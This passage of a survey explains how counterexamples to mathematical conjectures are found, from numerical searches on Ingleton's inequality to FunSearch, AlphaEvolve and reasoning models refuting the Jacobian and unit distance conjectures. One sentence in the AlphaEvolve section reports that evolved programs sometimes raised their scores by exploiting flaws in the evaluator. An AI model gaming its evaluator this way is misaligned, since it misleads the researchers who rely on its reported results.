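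They then transformed its entropy vector. Part of each variable's entropy may be private, meaning that the other three variables give no information about it. Private entropy increases the score's denominator without affecting the numerator, so subtracting it lowers the score to −0.0912597. A second transformation lowers it to −0.09243. The transformed vectors may not belong to any distribution, but Matúš and Csirmaz proved that distributions come arbitrarily close to them. Some distribution must therefore score below −0.089373, although they did not write one down.

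Boston and Nan combine both transformations in a modified score. It has the same numerator, but the denominator is

H(A,B,C) + H(A,B,D) + H(C,D) − 2H(A,B,C,D).

For the four-atom distribution this equals the total entropy, so the transformations gain nothing. For the 40-outcome distribution it is about 15% smaller. The ordinary score therefore ranks the two in the wrong order for this purpose. When Boston and Nan optimised the modified score directly, variables with only two values reached −0.09103635, which refutes the conjecture. The earlier climbs had covered variables of that size but missed this result because they used the ordinary score.

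With four values per variable, Boston and Nan reached −0.0925000777. Millions of further searches with eight values found nothing lower.

Inequalities limit the score from the other side:

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Lower limit from Shannon's inequalities alone | −0.25 |
| Lower limit with the Zhang–Yeung inequality | −0.16667 |
| Lower limit from Dougherty and colleagues | −3/19 ≈ −0.15789 |
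| Lower limit from Chang | −19/124 ≈ −0.15323 |
| Lowest value that distributions are known to approach (Boston and Nan) | −0.0925000777 |
| Conjectured minimum, now refuted | −0.089373 |

Chang's 2026 result is the first improvement on 3/19 since 2011. Chang first showed that the 213 constructions with copied variables in three published catalogues can't give a better limit than −5/32, or −0.15625. Chang then found a new construction, which adds six variables to the original four, by systematically modifying the published ones with help from ChatGPT, Codex and Claude. The proof combines 1,862 basic inequalities with 380 equations about the copies, and a short program checks the sum in exact fractions. The true minimum is still known only to lie between −0.1532 and −0.0925.

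### From decimals to an exact witness

The last step of the recipe is usually easy for an inequality without extra hypotheses. Entropy changes continuously with the probabilities, so rounding them to nearby fractions preserves a clear violation. Hypotheses such as "A and B are independent" are harder to handle because they are equations, which rounding generally breaks.

Boege (2022), in *No Eleventh Conditional Ingleton Inequality*, solved a problem of this kind. Studený had listed ten minimal sets of independence assumptions under which Ingleton's inequality is true, and asked whether there was an eleventh. Boege used a SAT solver to confirm which cases were still open. One distribution could settle them all if it met these four conditions and violated the inequality:

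- C and D are independent.
- A and C are independent given B.
- B and D are independent given A.
- A and B are independent given C and D.

No general algorithm is known for such questions, even when the number of values is fixed, because they mix polynomial equations with logarithms. Boege therefore combined algebra with numerical search.

With two values per variable, there are 16 probabilities. Boege set six of them to zero, following an earlier example, and solved the equations for the last three conditions, which left three free parameters. A standard optimiser found a local maximum with a violation of 0.0198, and a second search suggested that the region around it was full of violations.

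The first condition then determined one parameter from the other two through a formula containing a square root. For every value to be a fraction, the number under the root had to be a perfect square. Boege tried small denominators until the values 2/99 and 2/11 worked, which made the third parameter 10/693. This was outside the region Boege had been exploring, but the distribution still violated the inequality.

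The final check used whole numbers instead of decimals. When every probability is a fraction with denominator 693, each entropy is a sum of terms like (k/693) · log(693/k). Multiplying the violation by 693 turns it into the logarithm of a ratio of two whole numbers, each a product of powers such as 300³⁰⁰. The violation is real if the numerator is larger than the denominator. Both numbers have more than 5,000 digits, and the numerator is about 191 times the denominator, so the violation is real and there is no eleventh set of assumptions.

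### Local optima

The Ingleton score has many local maxima and minima, some of which are harmless duplicates. Boston and Nan found 16 best distributions for variables with two values and 82,944 for variables with four, but each group is a single distribution with its values relabelled or its variables swapped.

The main danger is that the search settles on an inferior optimum. In the search with eight values, Boston and Nan divided the problem into 255 cases, each with a different symmetry imposed. In about 100 of them, the search ended at the optimum for two values, spread over more outcomes. It only very occasionally reached the better optimum for four values. Reaching the same answer repeatedly is therefore weak evidence that nothing better exists, since that answer may just be the easiest to reach.

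Imposing a symmetry shrinks the search. With four values per variable there are 256 probabilities, but the best distribution has so much symmetry that only 20 of them can differ. The risk is that the true optimum lacks the chosen symmetry.

Violations can also be so rare that random sampling misses them. Khumalo, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Quantum Resource Landscape of Entropy Vector Space*, looked for quantum states that violate the quantum version of Ingleton's inequality, when only a few such states were known. One program learned by trial and error which operations to apply to a state, with a reward that grew as the state approached a violation. A second used conventional optimisation and could produce as many violating states as they wanted. Their statistics show that these states are extremely rare and lie in small, isolated regions.

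### Vanishing probabilities and tiny logarithms

Many optima lie at the edge of the space, where some probabilities are zero. Liu and Walsh therefore listed the possible supports (the sets of outcomes with positive probability) and optimised over each one separately. Up to relabelling, four variables have 2,665 supports with five outcomes, and only 29 of these can violate Ingleton's inequality. For 28 of the 29, the optimiser drove one probability towards zero and ended at the four-atom distribution. No support with up to seven outcomes gave a better ordinary score than that distribution.

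Edges are hard for an optimiser to handle because the slope of p · log(1/p) becomes infinite as p approaches zero. A tiny change in a near-zero probability can then outweigh changes in all the others. Small probabilities are also hard to distinguish from zero. In Boston and Nan's best distribution for two values, the smallest probabilities are about 0.00000002.

Floating-point arithmetic also introduces errors. The usual format, double precision, keeps about 16 significant digits. A naive program may evaluate 0 · log 0 as "not a number", although entropy formulas treat it as 0. Subtracting nearly equal entropies can leave mostly rounding error, so a program may report a slightly negative mutual information for independent variables.

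Rounding can hide real violations too, as a second result of Boege's illustrates. Ingleton's inequality is true if A is independent of C given B and also independent of D given B. One might hope to replace these assumptions with a penalty for breaking them, so that for some constant λ every distribution satisfies

I(A;B) ≤ I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D) + I(C;D) + λ · [I(A;C|B) + I(A;D|B)].

Boege refuted this for every λ with a family of distributions. Each starts with five outcomes of probability 1/5 and moves a small amount ε from one of them to a sixth. When ε is small, the right side minus the left is approximately

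ε · [ln(30ε) − 1 + 2λ ln 3],

in units based on natural logarithms. This is negative once ε is small enough, whatever the value of λ. For λ = 1, an ε just under 0.01 is enough. For λ = 10, ε must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, and for λ = 20 below about 10⁻²⁰. At that size, double precision rounds 1/5 − ε to 1/5, and an ordinary calculation can't detect the violation.

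## How do FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search by writing programs?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, search by changing a computer program that constructs the candidate, whereas a numerical search adjusts a list of probabilities directly. A language model edits the program, and an evaluator scores what the program constructs. Before these systems, researchers had trained neural networks to build candidates directly.

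### Neural networks that build graphs

Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, treated the construction of a graph as a game. A graph on n points has n(n − 1)/2 possible lines, so Wagner represented it as a string of that many digits, with 1 for each line included and 0 for each line left out. A neural network goes through the possible lines in order and gives a probability for including each one, based on the choices so far. The program draws many graphs this way, scores each finished graph and keeps the best few per cent. It then adjusts the network to make the choices behind those graphs more likely, and repeats. Applying the method to another conjecture requires changing only the score.

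One of the conjectures involved two properties of a connected graph. The matching number μ is the largest number of lines one can pick so that no two share a point. The other property, λ₁, is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix (the table that records which points have a line between them). The conjecture was

λ₁ + μ ≥ √(n − 1) + 1.

For 19 points, the right side is about 5.243. The network was set to minimise λ₁ + μ and reached 5.162 after 5,000 iterations, which took a few hours on an ordinary computer. The counterexample it found has two hubs, each attached to eight outer points, and a middle point attached to both hubs. Every line touches a hub, so μ = 2. If the outer points are labelled 1, the hubs √10 and the middle point 2, then the labels of each point's neighbours add up to √10 times its own label. In a connected graph with positive labels, that factor is always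 λ₁, so the left side is √10 + 2 ≈ 5.162.

Wagner learned afterwards that Stevanović had already refuted this conjecture, with a graph of 600 points.

A search can also be useful when it only comes close to a counterexample. Aouchiche and Hansen conjectured that a certain quantity computed from the distances in a graph is always positive. After a few days, the network's best graph on 30 points had a value of about 0.4, which is still positive. But the best graphs all consisted of a long path with a star near its middle. Wagner enlarged this pattern by hand and found a counterexample with 203 points.

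*Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023) reports that two Monte Carlo methods, which search by random sampling, refuted the conjecture about λ₁ + μ within seconds, so neural networks were not essential for such problems.

*PatternBoost* (Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues, 2024) combines a neural network with ordinary local search, which improves a candidate through small changes. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, trains on the best results and generates similar candidates, which become the starting points for the next round of local search. Each candidate is again represented as a string of 0s and 1s, with a comma after each row of the adjacency matrix.

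The researchers first tried this on graphs with 20 points and no triangles, which can have at most 100 lines. Starting from an empty graph, local search reached 99 lines in two of 40,000 attempts and never reached 100. After one round of training, it reached 100 in 46 of about 37,000 attempts.

PatternBoost also refuted a conjecture that had stood for 30 years. In a six-dimensional cube, one can get from any corner to any other in at most six steps along the edges. The conjecture gives a formula for how few edges can remain if this is still to hold. For dimension d, the formula is

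2ᵈ + C(d, ⌊d/2⌋) − 2,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of d. For d = 6 this is 64 + 20 − 2 = 82, out of the cube's 192 edges. With the number of remaining edges as the score to minimise, PatternBoost found a way to keep only 81. Anyone can check the result by computing the shortest path between each pair of the 64 corners.

A method tailored to a single problem can still do better. On a problem about 25-by-25 matrices, where higher scores are better, PatternBoost reached 5,101,230, while a search that the researchers spent two weeks designing by hand reached 5,200,384.

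### How FunSearch works

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch. The paper's main example is the cap set problem, which concerns lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of lists that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one.

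The lists that contain only 0s and 1s form a cap set, because three different digits would have to include a 2. For n = 8, this cap set contains 2⁸ = 256 of the 6,561 lists. FunSearch looks for larger cap sets.

1. **The skeleton.** The researchers write a program with one function missing. The program gives every list a priority, goes through the lists from highest to lowest priority, and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The result is therefore always a cap set. The missing function computes the priority, and the first version gives every list the same one.
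2. **The language model.** The system selects two earlier versions of the function, puts the lower-scoring one first, and asks a language model to write the next version. The model has no special training on the problem.
3. **The evaluator.** The evaluator runs the completed program and scores the function by the size of the cap set. It discards functions that crash or take too long.
4. **The islands.** The system stores the functions in several separate populations, called islands, and each prompt draws on only one of them. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best function from a surviving island.

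Islands serve much the same purpose as random restarts in numerical optimisation, because one island can get stuck on a mediocre idea while the others continue searching. The system favours short, high-scoring functions when it chooses which to include in a prompt.

The experiments used about a million samples from the language model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues regard the model as a source of varied programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea.

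In dimension eight, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists. Fawzi (2026), in *FunSearch*, gives the previous record as 496. Only four of 140 runs reached 512. The result is easy to check because any two lists determine the one list that would complete a line with them. A checker finds that third list for each of the 130,816 pairs and confirms that it is not in the set.

A new record refutes any conjecture that the old record was the maximum, but it does not show that the new record cannot be beaten. The largest possible size of a cap set in dimension eight is still unknown.

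### Why a short program can describe a large object

The 512 lists contain 4,096 digits, but a FunSearch function has at most about 20 lines. A short program can generate a large object if the object has a pattern that a loop or a symmetry can express. Most of the 2⁶⁵⁶¹ possible collections of lists in dimension eight have no such pattern, so a search over short programs skips nearly all of them. Skipping them helps if the best objects are regular, as they often are in mathematics. If the only counterexample to a conjecture is irregular, a search for short programs that construct it directly will probably miss it.

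People can also read a program and learn from it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to look for "admissible sets", which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. One of the functions it found treated 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and rotating the coordinates within any group left the resulting set unchanged. The researchers then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry. This smaller search space let them go up to 24 coordinates, where they found a set of 237,984 lists generated by a few lines of code.

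This raised the lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The growth rate is the constant C for which the largest cap set in n dimensions has roughly Cⁿ points, and its upper bound is about 2.756.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced FunSearch's successor in May 2025, in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, compare the two systems:

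| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that changes | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to evaluate a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a larger language model | No benefit | Better results |
| Scores optimised | One | Several at once |

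Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode, where the evolving program is a search algorithm rather than a program that constructs the object directly. The algorithm gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials. The evolved program may use any method, including a SAT solver or numerical optimisation. Search mode can also find irregular objects, because only the search algorithm has to be short enough to write down. However, the evolved programs are hard to interpret.

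In generalizer mode, the program must construct an object for any size n, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. Researchers can use this mode to look for the infinite families that some refutations require, though someone still has to prove that the construction works beyond the tested sizes. For one problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second system, Deep Think, proved a formula for its size, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean.

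### The study of 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They took solved and unsolved problems from the literature, mostly about how large or small some quantity can be. They reported every problem they tried, including failures and problems they tried only briefly.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. One improvement concerns the sum of two independent numbers drawn from the same distribution on an interval of length 1/2. The goal is to choose a distribution that makes the peak of the sum's probability density as low as possible. A uniform distribution gives a peak of 2. Another distribution gives π/2, or about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured to be the minimum. A density made of ten flat steps refutes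 that conjecture. The record before the study was 1.50992, and AlphaEvolve lowered it to 1.5032.

In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. The search used decimal approximations of the spheres' positions and added up how far the spheres overlapped. Once the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument guaranteed that an exact arrangement existed nearby.

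In one case the search exposed a mistake by the researchers. The problem was to find every pair of constants (α, β) for which

Σ|ξ|⁴ ≤ α Σ|z|⁴ + β (Σ|z|²)²

holds for all polynomials of degree n whose roots z add up to zero, where the ξ are the roots of the derivative. The researchers thought they knew the answer and asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all other pairs. Some of these pairs survived. For degree 5 and β = 0, they had expected the smallest possible α to be 0.6, but the search suggested about 0.543. They had overlooked a consequence of the condition that the roots add up to zero. They then conjectured two stronger inequalities, which Tang later proved.

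AlphaEvolve failed to refute several well-known conjectures, including Sidorenko's conjecture, Crouzeix's conjecture about matrices and several conjectures about the roots of polynomials. Sidorenko's conjecture is roughly that, among graphs with the same density of edges, random graphs contain the fewest copies of certain small graphs. The team tested the smallest open case and penalised candidates that were close to random. These failures are only weak evidence of a limitation in AlphaEvolve, because the conjectures may be true.

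Failures to match a known construction are more informative. One problem is to find polynomials with coefficients of 1 and −1 whose size varies little on the unit circle. AlphaEvolve's results were comparable to earlier ones up to about degree 40 but worse at higher degrees. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for a lower bound related to the density of prime numbers without being told what the problem was. It reached 0.938, although mathematicians had obtained 0.9926 by the same method in the nineteenth century.

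Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve does best when standard ideas are enough but nobody has had time to find the right combination, and that it is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new idea. AlphaEvolve needs a score that improves gradually. Programs sometimes raised their scores by exploiting flaws in the evaluator.

### How much help the system needed

Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, but the advice in the prompt often made a large difference. In one problem, the goal is to find the smallest set of a certain kind in a grid of q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve could leave out only about q log q points. When the team told it that it was possible to leave out about q^1.5 points, without saying how, it soon found such sets.

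Another problem is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The score is the set's size squared, divided by n, and lower is better. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 until the team gave it code for a classical construction, after which it reached 2.6390. Results were consistently better when the user was an expert on the problem.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months refining their problems before the system produced valid solutions. Much of that time went into finding hidden constraints and suitable scores. Refining the problem seems likely to be the harder part in agent foundations too, where many conjectures don't yet have a precise statement, let alone a score.

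### An example from information theory

Weindel and Heckel (2025), in *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes*, used FunSearch to find codes for messages that can lose digits in transmission. A single-deletion-correcting code is a set of equal-length binary words that lets a receiver always recover the original word after one digit is lost, so no two words in the set can become equal when each loses a digit. The goal is to find a code with as many words as possible.

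The best known codes, the Varshamov–Tenengolts codes, contain every word of length n in which the positions of the 1s add up to a multiple of n + 1. For n = 4, these words are 0000, 1001, 0110 and 1111. Deleting a digit from 1001 gives 001, 101 or 100, and deleting a digit from any of the other three words gives none of these. Mathematicians conjecture that these codes are the largest possible at every length, but have proved it only up to length 11.

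The skeleton is nearly the same as for cap sets. A priority function ranks all words, and the program adds each word unless it conflicts with one already in the code. In two of three runs, the search found functions whose codes reach the largest possible size at every length from 6 to 11. Weindel and Heckel proved that one function the search found produces the Varshamov–Tenengolts code at every length. These codes were probably in the language model's training data, but the function computes the rule in an unusual form, so Weindel and Heckel consider it a real rediscovery.

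The search had little chance of refuting the conjecture, because a counterexample would have to be longer than 11 digits and the evaluator scored only lengths up to 11. It stopped there because the number of words doubles with each extra digit. Some functions built optimal codes that differ from the known ones, but they did not do so at greater lengths.

For two deletions, conventional software did better than FunSearch. At length 18, a general-purpose graph solver found a code with 567 words, while FunSearch's best function gave 539. FunSearch did better for one deletion, where the rule it rediscovered gives 3,856 words at length 16 and the best graph solver found 2,657 within a day. These results fit the idea that program search does best when the answer has a simple pattern.

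The study also shows that a search can depend on removing duplicate functions. About two thirds of the functions stored on each island were duplicates written in different ways. When Weindel and Heckel stopped removing them, none of their three runs matched the optimal size at every length.

### Program search in late 2026

Fawzi, one of FunSearch's creators, says that researchers now use the approach very widely and that AlphaEvolve has helped with hundreds of mathematical problems. Open-source versions include OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

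Newer systems give the language model more control. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), an agent runs its own experiments on a program before submitting it to the evaluator. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a single agent that decides what to change and when to evaluate it, and records what it has learned.

Program search can be cheap. Using a small language model, Georgiev and colleagues beat the earlier record of 1.50992 for a few dollars, but the model could not find the best constructions for a harder problem. Weindel and Heckel spent $120 on each run when searching for codes that correct two deletions.

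The need for the evolutionary machinery is less clear. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, at $20 per problem. The first method samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The second shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. The first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second on six. The second also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably with a smaller budget. AlphaEvolve did far better on the spheres in 11 dimensions, with 593 against 438 for both simple methods and 402 for ShinkaEvolve. The team ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better.

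How the researchers stated the problem mattered more than which search method they used. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve and the three methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested had all lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482. Hints in the prompt can also distort comparisons. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three without them.

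Reasoning more before writing each program does not always help either. Weindel and Heckel let language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters reason at length before writing a function. This gave worse results on a fixed budget because the search could test fewer functions. Reasoning brought no improvement even with the same number of functions, because it tended to lead the models to drop unusual ideas in favor of generic ones. These were small models, so the finding may not apply to the strongest ones.

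The strongest reasoning models now solve open problems without evolutionary search. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists many problems posed by Paul Erdős that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 5.6 Pro models resolved, and ten results from an internal OpenAI model called Astra. One of these results is a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups. Program search would have been hard to apply to this conjecture because there is no obvious way to score how close two infinite groups come to being a counterexample.

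## What have language models refuted by reasoning?

A language model that reasons can look for a counterexample without scoring candidates. It reads the conjecture, uses knowledge of the subject to propose a construction, often writes and runs code to test it, and then gives an argument that the construction works. The argument can cover infinitely many objects, which program search can't do by scoring one object at a time. A calculation is enough to check a single finite object, but an argument is harder to check because someone has to read the proof or formalise it.

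### Three claims about noise

One of the first successes, from 2025, was a counterexample small enough to check by hand. In the problem, five people each vote yes or no by tossing a fair coin, and a rule turns the five votes into one outcome. An observer sees each vote with probability p and has to guess the outcome. The rule must be balanced, meaning it gives "yes" for exactly half of the 32 possible sets of votes. The conjecture was that majority vote makes the outcome easiest to guess for any odd number of voters and any p.

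Ivanisvili and Xie asked GPT-5 Pro to look for counterexamples to problems on a public list. After some numerical experiments, it suggested a rule for five voters that beats majority vote at p = 0.4. Up to relabelling, the rule has two leaders and three followers. If the leaders agree, their vote is the outcome; otherwise the followers decide by majority.

To compare the rules, define the observer's advantage as twice the probability of a correct guess, minus 1. It is 0 for a blind guess and 1 for certainty. Under majority vote the advantage depends only on how many votes are visible:

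| Visible votes | Probability at p = 0.4 | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07776 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2592 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 0.3456 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 0.2304 | 5/8 |
| 4 | 0.0768 | 5/8 |
| 5 | 0.01024 | 1 |

For example, an observer who sees one "yes" is right if at least two of the other four votes are also "yes". The probability of this is 11/16, so the advantage is 3/8. Multiplying each advantage by its probability and adding the results gives 0.42904.

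For the other rule, start with the three followers. The average advantage in guessing their majority is 1/2 if one or two of their votes are visible and 1 if all three are. At p = 0.4 this comes to 0.424. There are then three cases for the leaders:

- **Both visible (probability 0.16).** Half the time they agree and the outcome is certain. Otherwise the followers decide. The advantage is 1/2 + 0.424/2 = 0.712.
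- **One visible (probability 0.48).** The best guess is that leader's vote, which is right three times in four. The advantage is 0.5.
- **Neither visible (probability 0.36).** The followers decide half the time, and otherwise the observer knows nothing. The advantage is 0.424/2 = 0.212.

The total is 0.43024, so the conjecture is false. The observer guesses correctly 71.512% of the time under this rule and 71.452% of the time under majority vote. Brute force could also have found this counterexample, since there are only about 600 million balanced rules for five voters.

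The other two conjectures are about Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve. Take a random variable X and add independent Gaussian noise with variance t. As t grows, the probability density p(x) spreads out in the same way that heat does, and its Fisher information

J(t) = ∫ p′(x)² / p(x) dx

falls. Fisher information measures how steeply the density rises and falls. It is also twice the rate at which the variable's entropy grows with t, if entropy is measured with natural logarithms.

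The Gaussian completely monotone conjecture states that J(t) is positive, its first derivative is negative, its second is positive, and the signs keep alternating for all higher derivatives. The log-convexity conjecture states that the graph of log J(t) never bends downwards. Both are true if X is Gaussian with variance σ², because J(t) is then 1/(σ² + t). Log-convexity is the weaker claim, since every completely monotone function is log-convex. Gu and Sellke refuted the first conjecture in 2026, and Zou and colleagues refuted the second. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Sra, 2026) lists both among ten notable AI refutations of that year. A numerical search that tests only the first few derivatives could easily miss a violation of the first conjecture, which covers infinitely many.

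### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. Its Jacobian determinant, computed from the partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be reversed in a small region around it. The Jacobian conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map. For example, (x, y) → (x + y², y) has determinant 1, and (x, y) → (x − y², y) reverses it.

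The conjecture is usually dated to 1939, but *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over $\mathbb{C}^n$ and its Complete Resolution* (2026) traces the exact statement back to an 1884 paper by Ludwig Kraus. It was also on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century. Partial checks had found no counterexample. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced one in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives the map as

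f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader needs to check that the determinant is constant and that two different points map to the same point, so no inverse exists.

The first takes only fractions. At (0, 0, −1/4) every term with an x or a y vanishes, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

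f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The two points have the same image. So does a third, (−1, 3/2, 13/2).

The determinant looks laborious, but a change of coordinates makes it short. Where x isn't zero, let r = 1/x, s = y + 1/x and w = f₃. Substituting these into the formulas gives

f₁ = rs + s² − ws³

f₂ = 2r + 4s − 3ws²

f₃ = w

The map now has two stages, and the determinant of the whole is the product of the determinants of the stages. In the first stage, r depends only on x, and s only on x and y, so the determinant is the product of three derivatives:

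(−1/x²) · 1 · (−x³) = x.

In the second stage w stays fixed, so only the derivatives of f₁ and f₂ with respect to r and s matter:

s(4 − 6ws) − 2(r + 2s − 3ws²) = −2r.

The product is −2rx, which is −2 because r = 1/x. The determinant is a polynomial in x, y and z, so it must also be −2 where x = 0. The map therefore meets the hypothesis and violates the conclusion.

The same coordinates show why the map isn't one-to-one. Eliminating r from the formulas for f₁ and f₂ leaves

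f₃s³ − 2s² + f₂s − 2f₁ = 0.

Solving this cubic equation for s and working back to x, y and z gives the points that map to a given target. A cubic normally has three complex solutions, so a typical target has three points that map to it. For the target (−1/4, 0, 0), the equation reduces to s² = 1/4. Its two solutions give the points with x = 1 and x = −1, and the third point has x = 0, where these coordinates don't apply.

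Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged turns this into a counterexample in any higher dimension. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions. Gao (2026) reports in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples within a day, and that three days later Speyer explained the original geometrically, using the tangent lines of a curve. Gao, with help from Claude Fable 5, then constructed maps in four and five dimensions that send up to twelve points to a typical target.

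At first, nobody outside the project could tell how the model had found its map. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, recalls in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that only the use of AI was clear, and then derives such a map with elementary mathematics. Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that the model had found the map by brute force, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports. The number of possible maps supports his view, since three polynomials of these degrees have 239 coefficients in total, and allowing only whole numbers from −12 to 12 still leaves about 10³³⁴ candidates.

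The Gaussian moments conjecture, about averages of polynomials in normally distributed variables, implies the Jacobian conjecture, so it had to be false once the Jacobian conjecture was refuted. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes how a user told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether the Gaussian moments conjecture might have a small counterexample. The model constructed one in four variables with no further human input. Claude Fable 5 was shown that example and found one in three variables.

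### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart among n points in the plane. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n such pairs, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1.

Number theory improves on this. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances, so a grid of a million points has about 7.9 million pairs at distance 1. The prime factors of 65, 5 and 13, both leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying 65 by another such prime, such as 17, doubles the number of neighbours to 32. Larger grids allow more primes, so the number of neighbours grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

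Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs is at most n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. OpenAI's announcement, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, states that for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The model's proof didn't give a value for δ, but Will Sawin showed that 0.014 works.

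A scored search would have had almost no chance here. For a million points, n^1.014 is about 1.2 million pairs, far fewer than the grid has. Even for 10¹⁰⁰ points, the extra factor n^0.014 is only about 25. The conjecture covers all sufficiently large n, so refuting it required a construction for infinitely many arrangements and a proof that the number of pairs keeps growing fast enough.

The proof is correspondingly hard to check. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* quotes a mathematician on the effort to formalise an AI-generated proof, which seems to be this one. The proof relies on a theorem whose proof takes more than 100 pages and needs large parts of global class field theory, which classifies certain extensions of number systems such as the rational numbers. In 2025 the mathematician thought formalising that theory was a fantasy. People have also checked the argument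 without formalising it, and Sra cites a human-verified digest by Alon and colleagues.

*How much has discovery accelerated?* reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, had listed the conjecture among the ten most important a month before it was refuted. Within a week of the refutation, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

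### Less famous conjectures

Suvrit Sra's collection shows what the models do with problems that mainly specialists know. It has over 15 counterexamples from 12 months of work, mostly found with the Pro versions of OpenAI's GPT models. To be included, a conjecture must have appeared publicly before anyone looked for the counterexample, the counterexample must refute it exactly as stated, and others must be able to verify the result independently. The main ones are:

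| Conjecture or question | Model | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two questions by Borcea and Brändén about stable polynomials | GPT-5 Pro | 10 January |
| Alternating sums of matrix inverses | GPT Pro | 16 February |
| Log-concavity of the derivatives of a theta function | GPT-5.5 Pro | 22 February |
| Convexity of a ratio of Macdonald polynomials | GPT-5.6 Pro | 14 May |
| Variance-sensitive matrix Spencer conjecture | GPT-5.5 Pro | 24 May |
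| A mixed-norm inequality for matrices | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 13 July |
| Two more questions by Borcea and Brändén | GPT-5.6 Pro | 30 July |
| O'Donnell's matrix conjecture | GPT-5.6 Pro | August |

The February entry for GPT-5.5 is probably a mistake, since Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gives the model's release date as 23 April.

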